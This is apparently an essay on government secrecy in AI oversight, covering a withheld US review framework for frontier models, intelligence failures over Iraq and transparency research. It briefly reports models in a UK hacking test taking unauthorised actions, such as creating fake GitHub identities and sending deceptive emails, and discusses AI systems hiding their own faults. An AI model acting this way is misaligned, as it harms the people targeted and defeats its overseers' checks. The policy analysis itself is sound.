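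Inspectors at an AI laboratory would also learn things useful to a saboteur, such as the layout of the building, the arrangement of its equipment and perhaps the names of its most important staff. So a state that has threatened to sabotage its rival's data centres has given the rival a good reason to turn inspectors away, as Iraq did. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the opposite, that pressure will make reluctant states accept inspections because the alternative is worse. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on how much the monitors need to see. Hendrycks and Khoja mention methods for verifying the location of chips, and a saboteur would learn much less from these than from a tour of the building.

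### Policy, trigger and operation

A government considering sabotage makes at least three decisions: whether to have a policy of sabotaging rival projects at all, what would trigger an attack, and which operation to carry out. Nuclear powers have long made some of the equivalent decisions public and kept others secret. The US government publishes reviews of its nuclear policy that describe in general terms when it would consider using nuclear weapons, and China has pledged since 1964 not to use them first. Both governments hide their submarines' positions. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, described the American approach in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

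The risk of tipping off rivals is a weak reason to keep a sabotage policy secret. The Chinese government presumably assumes that American hackers are preparing to disrupt its AI projects, just as the US government assumes the reverse. An official announcement might prompt Chinese laboratories to improve their defences, but they already have reason to do so, and the announcement wouldn't tell them which flaw to look for.

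A defender of secrecy could argue that Washington should deliver the threat privately, as Ambassador Wisner did in India. That would be enough for deterrence, which requires only that the rival know about the threat. But once American officials have told Beijing, they can't justify keeping the policy from Americans by saying that Beijing might find out. They might still have diplomatic reasons to keep it private, since a public ultimatum is harder for the other side to accept. Those reasons would have to outweigh the public's interest in knowing about a policy that could start a war.

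The trigger for sabotage should also be mostly public, since a secret red line can't restrain anybody. A rival that knows the exact line may go right up to it, so officials may prefer to describe it loosely or draw it well short of the real danger. They also need to word the threat so that it doesn't reveal what they have learned by spying. A threat to act if a company lets AI systems run its research unsupervised reveals only what worries US officials, but a threat to act when a named laboratory's internal test score passes 80 would reveal that somebody has been reading the laboratory's results.

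The operation itself should stay secret, including its target, timing and means of access, but not necessarily for ever. If the rival laboratory finds the hidden access and closes it, secrecy is justified only to protect whatever else publication would expose, such as an informant or a method that still works elsewhere. American presidents must in any case notify congressional committees of covert action. If the policy is public, an operation under it is also a shallower secret in Pozen's sense, because citizens know that their government is prepared to sabotage foreign laboratories. They can argue about whether it should, even though they can't know whether an operation is under way.

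## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier models

The Trump administration has published neither the rules for its reviews of new American AI models nor the results. Even for sabotage, which is much more warlike, a government could publish its policy and still hide every operation.

### What the June order set up

Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. CBS News reported that he had cancelled an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA, CISA and other agencies 60 days to arrange reviews of the most capable models.

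Their job included developing a "classified benchmarking process", meaning secret tests of how good AI models are at hacking, and choosing the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides this after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a company can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and it can help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early, such as power grid operators that need to strengthen their defences. The partners get the model after the government's access period, so the public may wait much longer than 30 days. The order does not authorise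 compulsory licensing of new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out in July that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined. Reviewers could miss dangers if major developers did not take part, if the criteria were too narrow or if 30 days were too short. The government was already testing American models in private before June. According to the same briefing, NIST had earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their new models, and those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests either.

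The order changed which agencies matter most. It tells the agencies to consult NIST about the review in general, but leaves NIST off the list of offices that the NSA's director consults about the threshold. CAISI, the testing centre inside NIST, was still publishing its tests of Chinese models in July. It later stopped publishing, which may be unrelated to the framework, but Americans who want to know what new models can do now depend more on companies, independent researchers and the British government.

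### From the August deadline to the October letter

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the August 1 deadline, according to Axios. On August 4, White House staff went through the text with them and other large companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details.

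Details began leaking almost at once. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported, citing sources, that the text defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The text does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It is unclear how this definition fits with the NSA's threshold, which depends on hacking tests. The framework leaves out open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release, but The Daily Signal reported the same week that the administration was considering extending it to them.

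The sources said that during a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

Protect Democracy asked for the complete text of the framework on August 7, in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Director's office replied on August 17 that it had limited resources and needed more than 20 days. On September 1 Protect Democracy sued that office and three others. Its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to process the request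 faster. Two weeks later it narrowed the request to the text of the framework, the terms on which companies join the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

The government's October 30 answer came with an index that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. The 30 records total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny. The table compares what the June order classified with what officials have done.

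| Information | In the June order | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | Classified | Kept them secret, but may share assessments with developers |
| Threshold for a covered model | Part of the classified process | Kept it secret |
| Framework (7 pages) | Not classified | Withheld it as classified, as protected by a 2015 cybersecurity law, and as internal deliberation |
| Trusted partners (28 messages, 46 pages) | Not classified | Withheld them as classified, as protected by the 2015 law, and as confidential business information |
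| Legal authority (a 7-page draft of an executive order) | Not classified | Withheld it as internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Terms for joining Gold Eagle | Not classified | Listed no record of any |

It is unclear when officials classified the framework. It may already have been classified in August, when an official implied, perhaps loosely, that it was not. People normally need a security clearance to read a classified document, and neither Axios nor Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, mentioned clearance as a condition of attending the August briefing. This is consistent with the official's remark but doesn't prove that the framework was unclassified at the time.

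For the 28 messages, the government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. This complicates its position because the 2009 order on classification doesn't normally cover a company's own information. The government can answer that its selection of partners is its own information, and a judge may well agree.

The other grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. The 2015 law protects cyber threat warnings and defensive measures that companies share with the government, and rules that officials wrote for companies do not obviously fit either category. The exemption for internal deliberation also fits badly, because the White House has said the framework was complete by the deadline. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argued that the agencies had no executive privilege to claim. The government's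 best reply is probably that the text was still changing, and Forlini did describe the document at the August meeting as the current draft.

The first message about trusted partners in the index is dated June 25, five weeks before the framework, so officials were already deciding who could use a covered model before they had finished writing the procedure for it. On June 26, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the Foundation for American Innovation, complained that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The messages may concern that model.

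### The case for hiding it

Good hacking tests would help a foreign laboratory even if it never took part in an American review. Its engineers could run the tests after each round of training and keep the changes that raised the score. They would also learn which skills the NSA thinks matter most, and they wouldn't have to write the tests themselves.

A developer could also use published tests to evade them, by training a model to do badly on those tests and well on everything else. But the government describes its review as voluntary, so a company would have reason to cheat only if declining were risky.

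The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only. A post from the Foundation for American Innovation made the same charge from the right, citing the administration's decision to revoke public access to Fable, an Anthropic model, because of security fears. The Congressional Research Service also noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. If the critics are right, officials have a better reason to hide the tests from American companies, but the companies also have a better claim to see the rules, because the government is in effect deciding what they may sell. Anyone who defends the secrecy as a guard against cheating has to accept that the review is not really optional.

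The framework has little to do with China. Chinese laboratories have no tests to evade because they don't submit models to Washington, and the framework leaves out open models, which include most of the Chinese models that worry American officials.

The strongest reason to hide part of the framework is that a review may create another copy of an unreleased model for thieves to target. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers. If the framework explains where the government stores models, who guards them and what the access logs record, a Chinese intelligence officer could use those passages to plan a theft. Officials could black out those passages, but they claim that they can't reasonably separate anything in the 60 pages from the secrets and release it. Yet if Axios' sources are right, one sentence assures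 developers that the framework doesn't restrict open models after release, and it is hard to see how publishing that sentence could cause "grave damage to national security".

The head start that Semafor's columnist wanted to protect is worth having, and it is a reason to delay publishing the testers' findings. But Beijing would not catch up with the testers by reading how a company applies for a review.

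### Who gains from private rules

Stan (2026) observed in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only the big companies have read the framework, and complained that secrecy protects them from smaller competitors, whatever its effect on China.

The unpublished framework could favour large AI companies in several ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a chance to shape the rules before anyone else saw them. Companies that attended the August meeting can plan around a review, while a start-up has to guess whether its next model will need one. Customers may also come to prefer models that the government has reviewed. Smaller laboratories and makers of open models told Nolan they feared this most, because open models have no clear way into the review and customers might switch to "government-approved" closed ones.

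The advantage extends to the leading companies' customers. A bank that officials accept as a trusted partner can start using a new model to find flaws in its own systems before its competitors can do the same. Outsiders don't know how officials choose these partners, or whether a bank can ask to become one.

Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, objected on behalf of the public: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The Center for Democracy and Technology's letter also objected on the public's behalf.

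The review also burdens the leading companies, whose own staff may lose much of their access to their best model for up to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service expected participants to face probing questions about how they designed and trained their models. Britain's AISI estimated that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the closed ones at hacking, so a 30-day delay could use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. Smaller companies that stay outside the framework avoid this delay, which is why some observers thought that leaving open models out would help the companies that are trying to catch up.

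Nobody has yet shown that a particular company lost customers or delayed a product because it couldn't read the framework. For now, the claim that secrecy favours incumbents is a plausible prediction about a programme that is only a few months old. But publishing the seven pages without the passages about storage would remove most of the incumbents' advantage while barely harming security. Disclosing the trusted partners would be harder, because the big companies' customer lists are confidential.

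### Which parts pass the test

Officials treat the framework and everything around it as one secret. Beijing would gain much more from some parts than from others.

All four premises hold for the hacking tests. China presumably doesn't have them and could train its models on them, and the public gains little from reading the individual problems. Officials could still publish one or two retired problems and a general description of the skills the tests measure.

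Whether to keep **the threshold** secret is a closer call. Suppose models' hacking ability runs from 0 to 100 and an analyst in Beijing doesn't know where the threshold lies. Each time she learns whether a particular model was covered, she can rule out part of the scale. If *n* models and the threshold are placed at random on the scale, these *n* + 1 points divide it into *n* + 2 pieces with the same average length. The analyst can narrow the threshold's location to the two pieces on either side of it, which together average 2/(*n* + 2) of the scale. On average, two known cases narrow the range to half the scale and six to a quarter, but it takes 18 to narrow it to a tenth.

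She will learn slowly, particularly as companies don't have to reveal whether their models were covered. But it is not clear what she would do with the answer. She would know how much hacking ability alarms the NSA, but a Chinese laboratory has its own reasons to build the best model it can. So the threshold seems to fail the use premise for Beijing, though officials may still want to keep the exact number from American companies. They could publish a description instead, for example that the threshold is about the level at which a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help.

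Almost none of the premises of the argument for secrecy hold for the framework's definitions. Reporters have published the main ones, and if Harris and Harris are right that Chinese intelligence has sources inside all the leading laboratories, Beijing may have the full text. The phrase "state-of-the-art" is of no use to a Chinese official, but a proper definition, if there is one, could be very useful to an American start-up trying to work out whether the review applies to it.

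The names of the trusted partners are the most difficult item to publish safely. A list of organisations that have an unreleased hacking model would show a foreign spy where to steal access to it, and the spy would start with whichever partner had the worst security. Publishing the names before the model's release would therefore be dangerous. The danger mostly disappears once everybody can use the model, though a partner might still want anonymity for commercial reasons. Meanwhile, officials could publish the number of partners, their industries and the criteria for choosing them. The number was not secret when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, since the press reported that about 40 organisations had the model.

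Officials could also disclose whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists this among the things outsiders don't know. The British government needs this information, which would be of little use to the Chinese government.

**Publishing the number of reviews** would help a rival only if the number were very small. If the government announced a single review in a month when one laboratory was known to be finishing a model, anyone could guess which model it was. An annual total would avoid that. It would also show voters whether companies are refusing to take part, which they can't otherwise judge and which the Congressional Research Service identified as a possible gap in the scheme. Neither the companies nor the administration has to reveal who participated. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to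 announce that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

Test results should be separated into detailed logs and general findings, as in the example of the simulated power station. The logs can stay secret until repairs are made, but general findings are less sensitive, and the government sometimes publishes them when it wants to reassure people. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on December 3 the White House repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". If officials can publish a reassuring conclusion without harming national security, they need a specific reason to withhold a worrying one of the same kind.

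China can also learn a lot about American models from British reports. In August Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Among other things, the models created fake identities on the programming site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The institute had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the figures don't describe how the public versions behave. American officials who withhold similar findings about the same models can't assume that China doesn't already know them.

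Whether to disclose the rules on appeals is the easiest question to decide, because China gains nothing from learning whether a company such as Anthropic can appeal. The June order provides no way for a company to challenge a finding that its model is covered, and it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The framework may contain an appeals procedure, but the public doesn't know.

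The legal authority for the reviews belongs with these open items. Officials withheld the May 24 draft of the order, which Trump signed in its final form nine days later. They could keep the lawyers' debate private and still publish a page explaining which laws they rely on.

### Since the October letter

Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of November 6. A ruling could take years. One organisation requested records in January 2020, and the federal appeals court in Washington decided its case five years later (D.C. Circuit, 2025). If Protect Democracy waits as long, the framework it gets will cover models that companies stopped selling years earlier.

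The administration has been more willing to publish its arrangements for companies to police themselves. On September 29, a month before the letter, six companies signed a one-page White House accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists among its terms internal controls to stop models from hacking into other systems and an independent external auditor. At the December 3 meeting, the White House and the signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed that the companies would hire an auditor by December 31 and that board committees should meet by January 31 to check compliance. The reported statement set no date for publishing the review framework.

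On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration now officially calls "super intelligence". Gizmodo reported that month that he had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, had argued in August that AI oversight belonged in a civilian agency, "not buried inside the national security apparatus". Clayton's appointment seems to go the other way, because the agencies he oversees work mostly in secret. But the force must also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about February 1. If officials want to publish the rules of the reviews, that report would be an obvious place to do it.

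Congress may get the framework before then. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and take control in January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists AI companies among the subjects that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate. A committee could subpoena the seven pages, read them in a closed session and question officials about the rules without Beijing learning anything. It is less certain which committee would do it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against one to protect their committees' powers.

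## How secrecy leads to mistakes

Until a court or a committee of Congress obtains the US review framework, only the officials who wrote it and the companies they briefed can notice a flaw in it. Neither group has much reason to complain, because officials rarely point out faults in their own work and the companies want quick approval for their next models. Secrecy can therefore do damage even when everyone is honest.

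Secrecy leads to mistakes partly because fewer people can check the work. Suppose a safety test has a flaw, and each expert who reads its design has a 2 per cent chance of spotting it. If 30 experts read it, there is a 55 per cent chance that they all miss the flaw. If 300 read it, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent. These figures hold only if the readers think independently, which people with the same employer and training seldom do. If a quarter of flaws rest on an assumption that everybody with a security clearance shares, 300 cleared readers will still miss about 25 per cent of all flaws.

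Governments also divide secrets into compartments, so that one spy can't betray everything. This is good protection, but two facts that contradict each other can stay in separate compartments for years without anybody reading both.

Secrecy also makes disagreement harder and riskier. An economist who thinks an official forecast is wrong can publish her own and build a reputation if she proves right, but an intelligence analyst has to persuade the bosses whose judgement she is questioning, and may go to prison if she takes her doubts to a newspaper. So errors tend to be discovered late, after officials have acted on them.

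### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, five months before the United States invaded Iraq, US intelligence agencies stated in a secret joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. According to the Arms Control Association, a presidential commission later told George W. Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about these weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) concluded that the evidence available at the time did not support most of the estimate's main judgements.

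The biological claims relied heavily on a defector code-named Curveball, whom American agencies could not question directly. CIA officers knew of doubts about his reliability, but the agency did not send the relevant cables to most of the biological weapons analysts who worked elsewhere. Those analysts knew how much the assessments depended on Curveball but did not know about the doubts. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reports that James Pavitt, a senior CIA official, had heard of "handling problems" with Curveball but did not know that the assessments depended mainly on him.

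The agencies also disagreed about some aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, thought they probably weren't. The argument began in spring 2001, but George Tenet, who ran the CIA and coordinated the other agencies, told the senators that he hadn't heard of it until September 2002. The CIA tested the tubes without inviting the Department of Energy. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," a CIA analyst explained.

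Two CIA analysts lost their positions for "causing waves" when they questioned Curveball's reliability, according to the nuclear policy expert Cirincione (2005). The Senate committee found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Both findings can be true, since an agency can punish dissent without any politician asking it to. Walter Slocombe, a member of the presidential commission, also saw no overt political interference but described a mindset that was unreceptive to alternative views, according to the Wilson Center's *The WMD Commission Report*.

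### What the public version left out

Three days after the agencies finished the secret estimate, the government published a version for the public. The secret version said "we judge" that Iraq's biological weapons programme was mostly larger than before the 1991 Gulf War, but the public version stated this as fact. The official in charge said he avoided "we" for stylistic reasons, because readers might not know who "we" were. The public version also dropped the admission that the agencies had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical stockpile.

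Officials justified another omission as a way to avoid tipping off a rival. The secret text named the Department of Energy as the agency that doubted the tubes were for centrifuges, but the public text said only that "some" specialists thought they were for conventional weapons. Officials told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that they kept disagreements between agencies out of public documents because Iraq might learn that its rocket explanation was believable and use it as a cover story.

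But Iraq could already read in the public paper that some American specialists believed this explanation. Naming the department might have made the cover story more convincing to other governments, which would have mattered if the tubes had been for centrifuges. That risk was small, and because the department was not named, Americans debating a war did not learn from the paper that the doubters included their government's own nuclear experts. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003), an outside research group, wrote that the administration admitted the extent of the dissent only after the institute had revealed it, and then tried to discredit the dissenters' analysis.

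### Errors that secrecy did not cause

Most analysts began by assuming that Iraq was hiding weapons, as it had done before 1991. After UN inspectors left in 1998, American agencies had no human source inside Iraq reporting on its weapons. Intelligence collectors were told to find out how many weapons Iraq had and where they were, not whether it had any. When inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active programmes, many analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience. More openness would not have given the agencies the sources they lacked, and the analysts rejected contrary evidence they already had.

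Haste was not the main cause either. The agencies wrote the estimate in about three weeks instead of the usual months, and skipped peer review and the panel of outside experts. A senior official defended this by saying outsiders would have been "an amen chorus". The senators thought more time would have corrected only minor inaccuracies.

Secrecy hid how weak the evidence was. According to the 2002 US intelligence estimate, Iraq might have had up to 500 tonnes of chemical agents. Even readers with clearances could not see that this figure rested largely on a suspicion that Iraq had moved chemical weapons that spring, which in turn rested largely on sightings of a particular type of tanker truck. American analysts had overestimated the number of Soviet missiles in a similar way forty years earlier.

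Withholding information from analysts doesn't always lead to error. The CIA also kept details of its sources on Iraq and al-Qaeda from analysts at other agencies, but its assessment was still accurate as far as the senators could tell in 2004. Officials had repeatedly questioned CIA analysts about the subject, and when some analysts went back to check, they found reports they had overlooked. So persistent questions can improve secret work if someone with access thinks to ask them.

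### How much is needlessly secret?

Officials may lose their careers for classifying too little but seldom face consequences for classifying too much. In 1997 the bipartisan Moynihan Commission described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public cannot know, and it urged the government to keep fewer secrets. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that agencies had many penalties for sharing information and few rewards. In 2022 Avril Haines, then director of national intelligence, wrote to two senators that flaws in the classification system were harming national security.

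People who discuss overclassification often quote percentages. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, said that about three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. A Pentagon official told a congressional hearing in 2004 that the share might be about half. Kean was describing his impression of documents on one subject, and the official was giving a rough opinion. Neither had asked independent reviewers to judge a random sample. The two figures may also measure different things, since a document can be kept secret for too long, or marked Top Secret when it should be Confidential, even if it was right to classify it at first.

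In 2016 the office that oversees classification reported that agencies had declassified 55 per cent of the old records they reviewed. This count shows only that those records no longer needed to be secret, and many may have been worth keeping secret 25 years earlier.

Individual cases are better evidence that excessive secrecy does harm. In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Over-classification* (2023), Henry Sokolski wrote that American troops in Afghanistan bought lower-quality commercial satellite images because the government's own images arrived too late or were too secret to share with allied soldiers. He blamed bureaucratic caution and more than 2,000 guidebooks on what to classify, some of which contradict each other. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces the images, took five months to replace its 65 guidebooks with one. It now updates the book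 at least five times a year and reviews any appeal against a classification within 30 days. Sokolski runs an organisation that campaigns for such reforms, and he gave no figures on whether errors fell. But the example shows that an agency whose work is mostly secret can reduce needless secrecy.

### Training the most advanced AI in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, applied similar reasoning to AI in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system at least as good as the best human experts at every mental task. Kokotajlo expected that the first company to build AGI would hide it for months while using it to build more powerful systems. He thought the company would fear a public backlash and faster competition, and that the White House would help keep the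 secret.

If these decisions stayed secret, a few dozen people would have to work out whether an AI system was safe. They would write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system won't cause serious harm. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their worries to take seriously. They would hesitate to consult outside experts because each one might leak.

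The danger is greater than with an ordinary faulty product because an AI system might hide its own faults. Kokotajlo distinguished failures that a system tries to conceal from those it doesn't. Developers can find and repair unconcealed failures after the system is in use. If a system more capable than its developers conceals a failure, they may never be able to do so, so they need to find the flaw in the safety case before the system is used.

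Kokotajlo once believed that openness would cause a dangerous race. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals were racing nearly as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out what American companies were doing. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, which hid its work on the first atomic bombs from most of Congress but not from Soviet spies.

He proposed that once a company's systems reach a certain level, it should publish their scores on tests of ability, along with its safety case. Employees could publicly criticise the safety case. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to the systems the company uses internally, but the model weights would stay secret. He was less confident in these proposals than in the diagnosis, and he admitted that the same few people would still make the decisions.

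The Hugging Face break-in somewhat supports his argument, because a larger group of reviewers might have recognized what OpenAI's June alarm meant. But nobody knows whether outsiders would have understood it in time, and most of the 10,000 researchers might use their access to study other questions.

### Reviewers inside the secret

Governments could get more scrutiny without publishing anything by giving security clearances to outside experts. This would answer much of Kokotajlo's objection if there were many experts and they chose their own evidence. Such a review can fail, as it did when the CIA hired outside contractors to study the aluminium tubes. The agency gave the contractors only its own information, and they finished in a day. American AI companies have promised to hire auditors, and the same problem could arise if the companies decide what the auditors see.

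Another option is a red team, a group assigned to attack a plan or argue against a conclusion. US intelligence agencies had red teams in 2002 but didn't use them on the central question of whether Iraq had active weapons programmes, because nobody saw the need. A red team that managers call in only when they have doubts will miss the cases in which everyone is confident. For a decision such as approving a very powerful model, red-team review would have to be compulsory.

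Others worry that openness would speed up the race. In a discussion of *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, one reader argued that Kokotajlo's measures would reveal promising lines of research and help companies raise money for them, and that competitors could train their own models on the new system's outputs. The reader added that American companies probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Another participant replied that people in the industry and investors already know roughly what is happening, and that what matters is whether a closer race would make companies spend less on safety.

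The argument for secrecy is strongest against giving thousands of people access to a system, since a Chinese company could obtain its answers through a dishonest researcher. Publishing test scores reveals less, though an impressive score could still persuade Beijing to spend more on AI. A safety case consists mostly of reasons to believe that a system will behave safely, and most of these would not help anyone build a system faster. A company could remove any passage that describes a new training method.

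### When openness makes discussion worse

People may also speak less honestly when they know others will read their words. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), the economist Andrea Prat modelled an expert who wants to look competent to an employer. He showed that letting the employer see what the expert does, as well as the results, can make the expert's decisions worse, because the expert then has a reason to ignore his own information and do what people expect of a competent person.

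In a simplified example with invented numbers, half of all safety testers always judge correctly and the other half guess by tossing a coin. No tester knows which kind he is, and 70 per cent of models are safe. A good tester calls a model safe 70 per cent of the time and a guesser 50 per cent. An employer who assumes that testers report honestly will put the chance that a tester is good at 58 per cent if he says "safe" and 38 per cent if he says "dangerous". A tester who cares only about his reputation will therefore say "safe" even when his test indicates danger.

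The incentive changes if the employer later learns which models were dangerous. A tester whose test indicates danger will be right 56 per cent of the time if he reports it, and a correct answer raises the chance that he is a good tester to 67 per cent, so honesty now helps his reputation.

Economists have tested ideas like these on the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff recorded meetings to help them write the minutes, but most members didn't know that the staff kept full transcripts. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the committee agreed to publish the transcripts after five years. Researchers could therefore compare what members said before and after they learned that the public would eventually read their words.

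In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Ellen Meade and David Stasavage recorded whether members voiced disagreement with the interest rate that the chairman, Alan Greenspan, proposed. Members became less willing to do so after 1993. The economy and the committee's membership were also changing, so the comparison can't rule out other causes.

Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Prat tried to separate the effect of publicity from that of changes in the economy, partly by comparing new members with experienced ones, in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018). New members have more of a reputation to build, so publicity should affect them more, whereas changes in the economy should affect everyone. The economists used software to sort members' words into topics. After 1993, new members brought more topics and more figures to the discussion of the economy,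 which suggests better preparation. In the debate on interest rates that followed, they engaged less with their colleagues and conformed more. The economists also measured how far members' choice of topics influenced what others said later, and concluded that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the harm of conformity. But influence over a conversation is only an indirect sign of good judgement, and the study did not show that interest-rate decisions improved.

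### Candour in AI decisions

The Federal Reserve studies give officials a reason to keep records of AI security discussions secret for some years. A tester may warn more openly that a popular model is dangerous if his words won't be in the newspaper the next week. This argument has nothing to do with China. It also doesn't extend to finished decisions such as the review framework, and the Federal Reserve itself publishes its interest rate decisions immediately.

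Closed meetings don't guarantee candour. The analysts who studied Iraq worked in secret and still conformed, because their managers were watching. Officials who fear their superiors more than they fear the public need protection from those superiors, and secrecy can make that protection harder to arrange.

Publishing a safety case might well have both of the effects the economists found. Its writers would probably prepare more carefully, knowing that critics would look for errors, but they might also leave out doubts that could embarrass the company. Kokotajlo's proposal to let employees criticise the document publicly would help if they believed the company wouldn't retaliate.

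AI officials also learn less than central bankers about whether they were right. If they delay a model, nobody sees what would have happened had it been released on time, so they may never discover that the delay was unnecessary. If they approve a dangerous one, they may blame its users. They could learn more by writing down checkable predictions, for example that criminals won't be able to use a particular model to break into hospital networks within a year of its release. They could publish the prediction after the year is over, when rivals would learn very little from it and readers could see whether the testers had been right.

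## How secrecy protects abuse and entrenches power

Officials may be glad when an outsider finds an honest mistake, but those who broke the law, or who want more power than it gives them, have a strong reason to keep outsiders away and can use a foreign rival as an excuse. The 2009 order on classification forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but someone has to read a document to discover that it was classified for those reasons.

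### The crash at Waycross

On October 6, 1948, an engine caught fire on a B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment, and the plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three engineers from RCA, an Air Force contractor. The engineers' widows sued the government for damages. Their lawyers asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the surviving crew.

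The Secretary of the Air Force refused to release the report because the plane had been on a highly secret mission. The Air Force's chief lawyer added that he could not hand over the material "without seriously hampering national security". He offered to let the survivors testify about anything unclassified, but the widows declined. The trial judge wanted to read the report privately to decide whether it contained secrets. When the government wouldn't show it to him, he treated negligence as proved and ruled for the widows, and an appeals court agreed.

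In March 1953, in *United States v. Reynolds*, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. It held that the government may withhold evidence if there is a reasonable possibility that military secrets are involved. Judges must decide whether the claim is justified, but they should not endanger the secret by insisting on seeing the evidence, even alone. The justices also thought the widows had little need for the report, since the widows had turned down the chance to question the crew. The justices ruled without reading the report. In June the widows settled for a total of $170,000.

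The report, which became public in 2000, described an engine fire and poor maintenance. It revealed little about the secret equipment except that the plane was carrying some, which newspapers had reported at the time.

The families went back to court and accused the government of fraud. An appeals court ruled against them in 2005, reasoning that a Soviet spy might have cared to learn that the mission needed a plane that could drop bombs and fly above 20,000 feet. This is the mosaic theory again, and it isn't absurd, since those details might have hinted at what the equipment was for. But the Soviet Union had been flying its own copy of the B-29 since 1947, so it already knew a lot about the plane. The Air Force could also have kept less secret by blacking out the two details and handing over the pages about the engine.

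Nobody has proved that officials meant to hide negligence. They may have refused out of habit, or because they worried about the equipment. But an honest officer and a dishonest one would have sent the court the same statement, and the justices had adopted a rule that kept them from telling the two apart.

The state secrets privilege rests on *Reynolds*, and judges who face a claim of privilege still seldom look at the evidence. In 2011 the Supreme Court went further in a dispute over a stealth aircraft that the Navy had ordered from two contractors. It held that when a trial would disclose state secrets, courts may refuse to decide the claims and leave both sides without a remedy. An AI company that challenged a secret finding about its model might be treated the same way.

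### Griswold's eleven items

In June 1971 the New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War that Daniel Ellsberg had leaked. The Nixon administration went to court to stop it. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case in the Supreme Court, gave the justices a secret brief listing 11 items whose publication, he said, would do "great and irreparable harm". The Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three.

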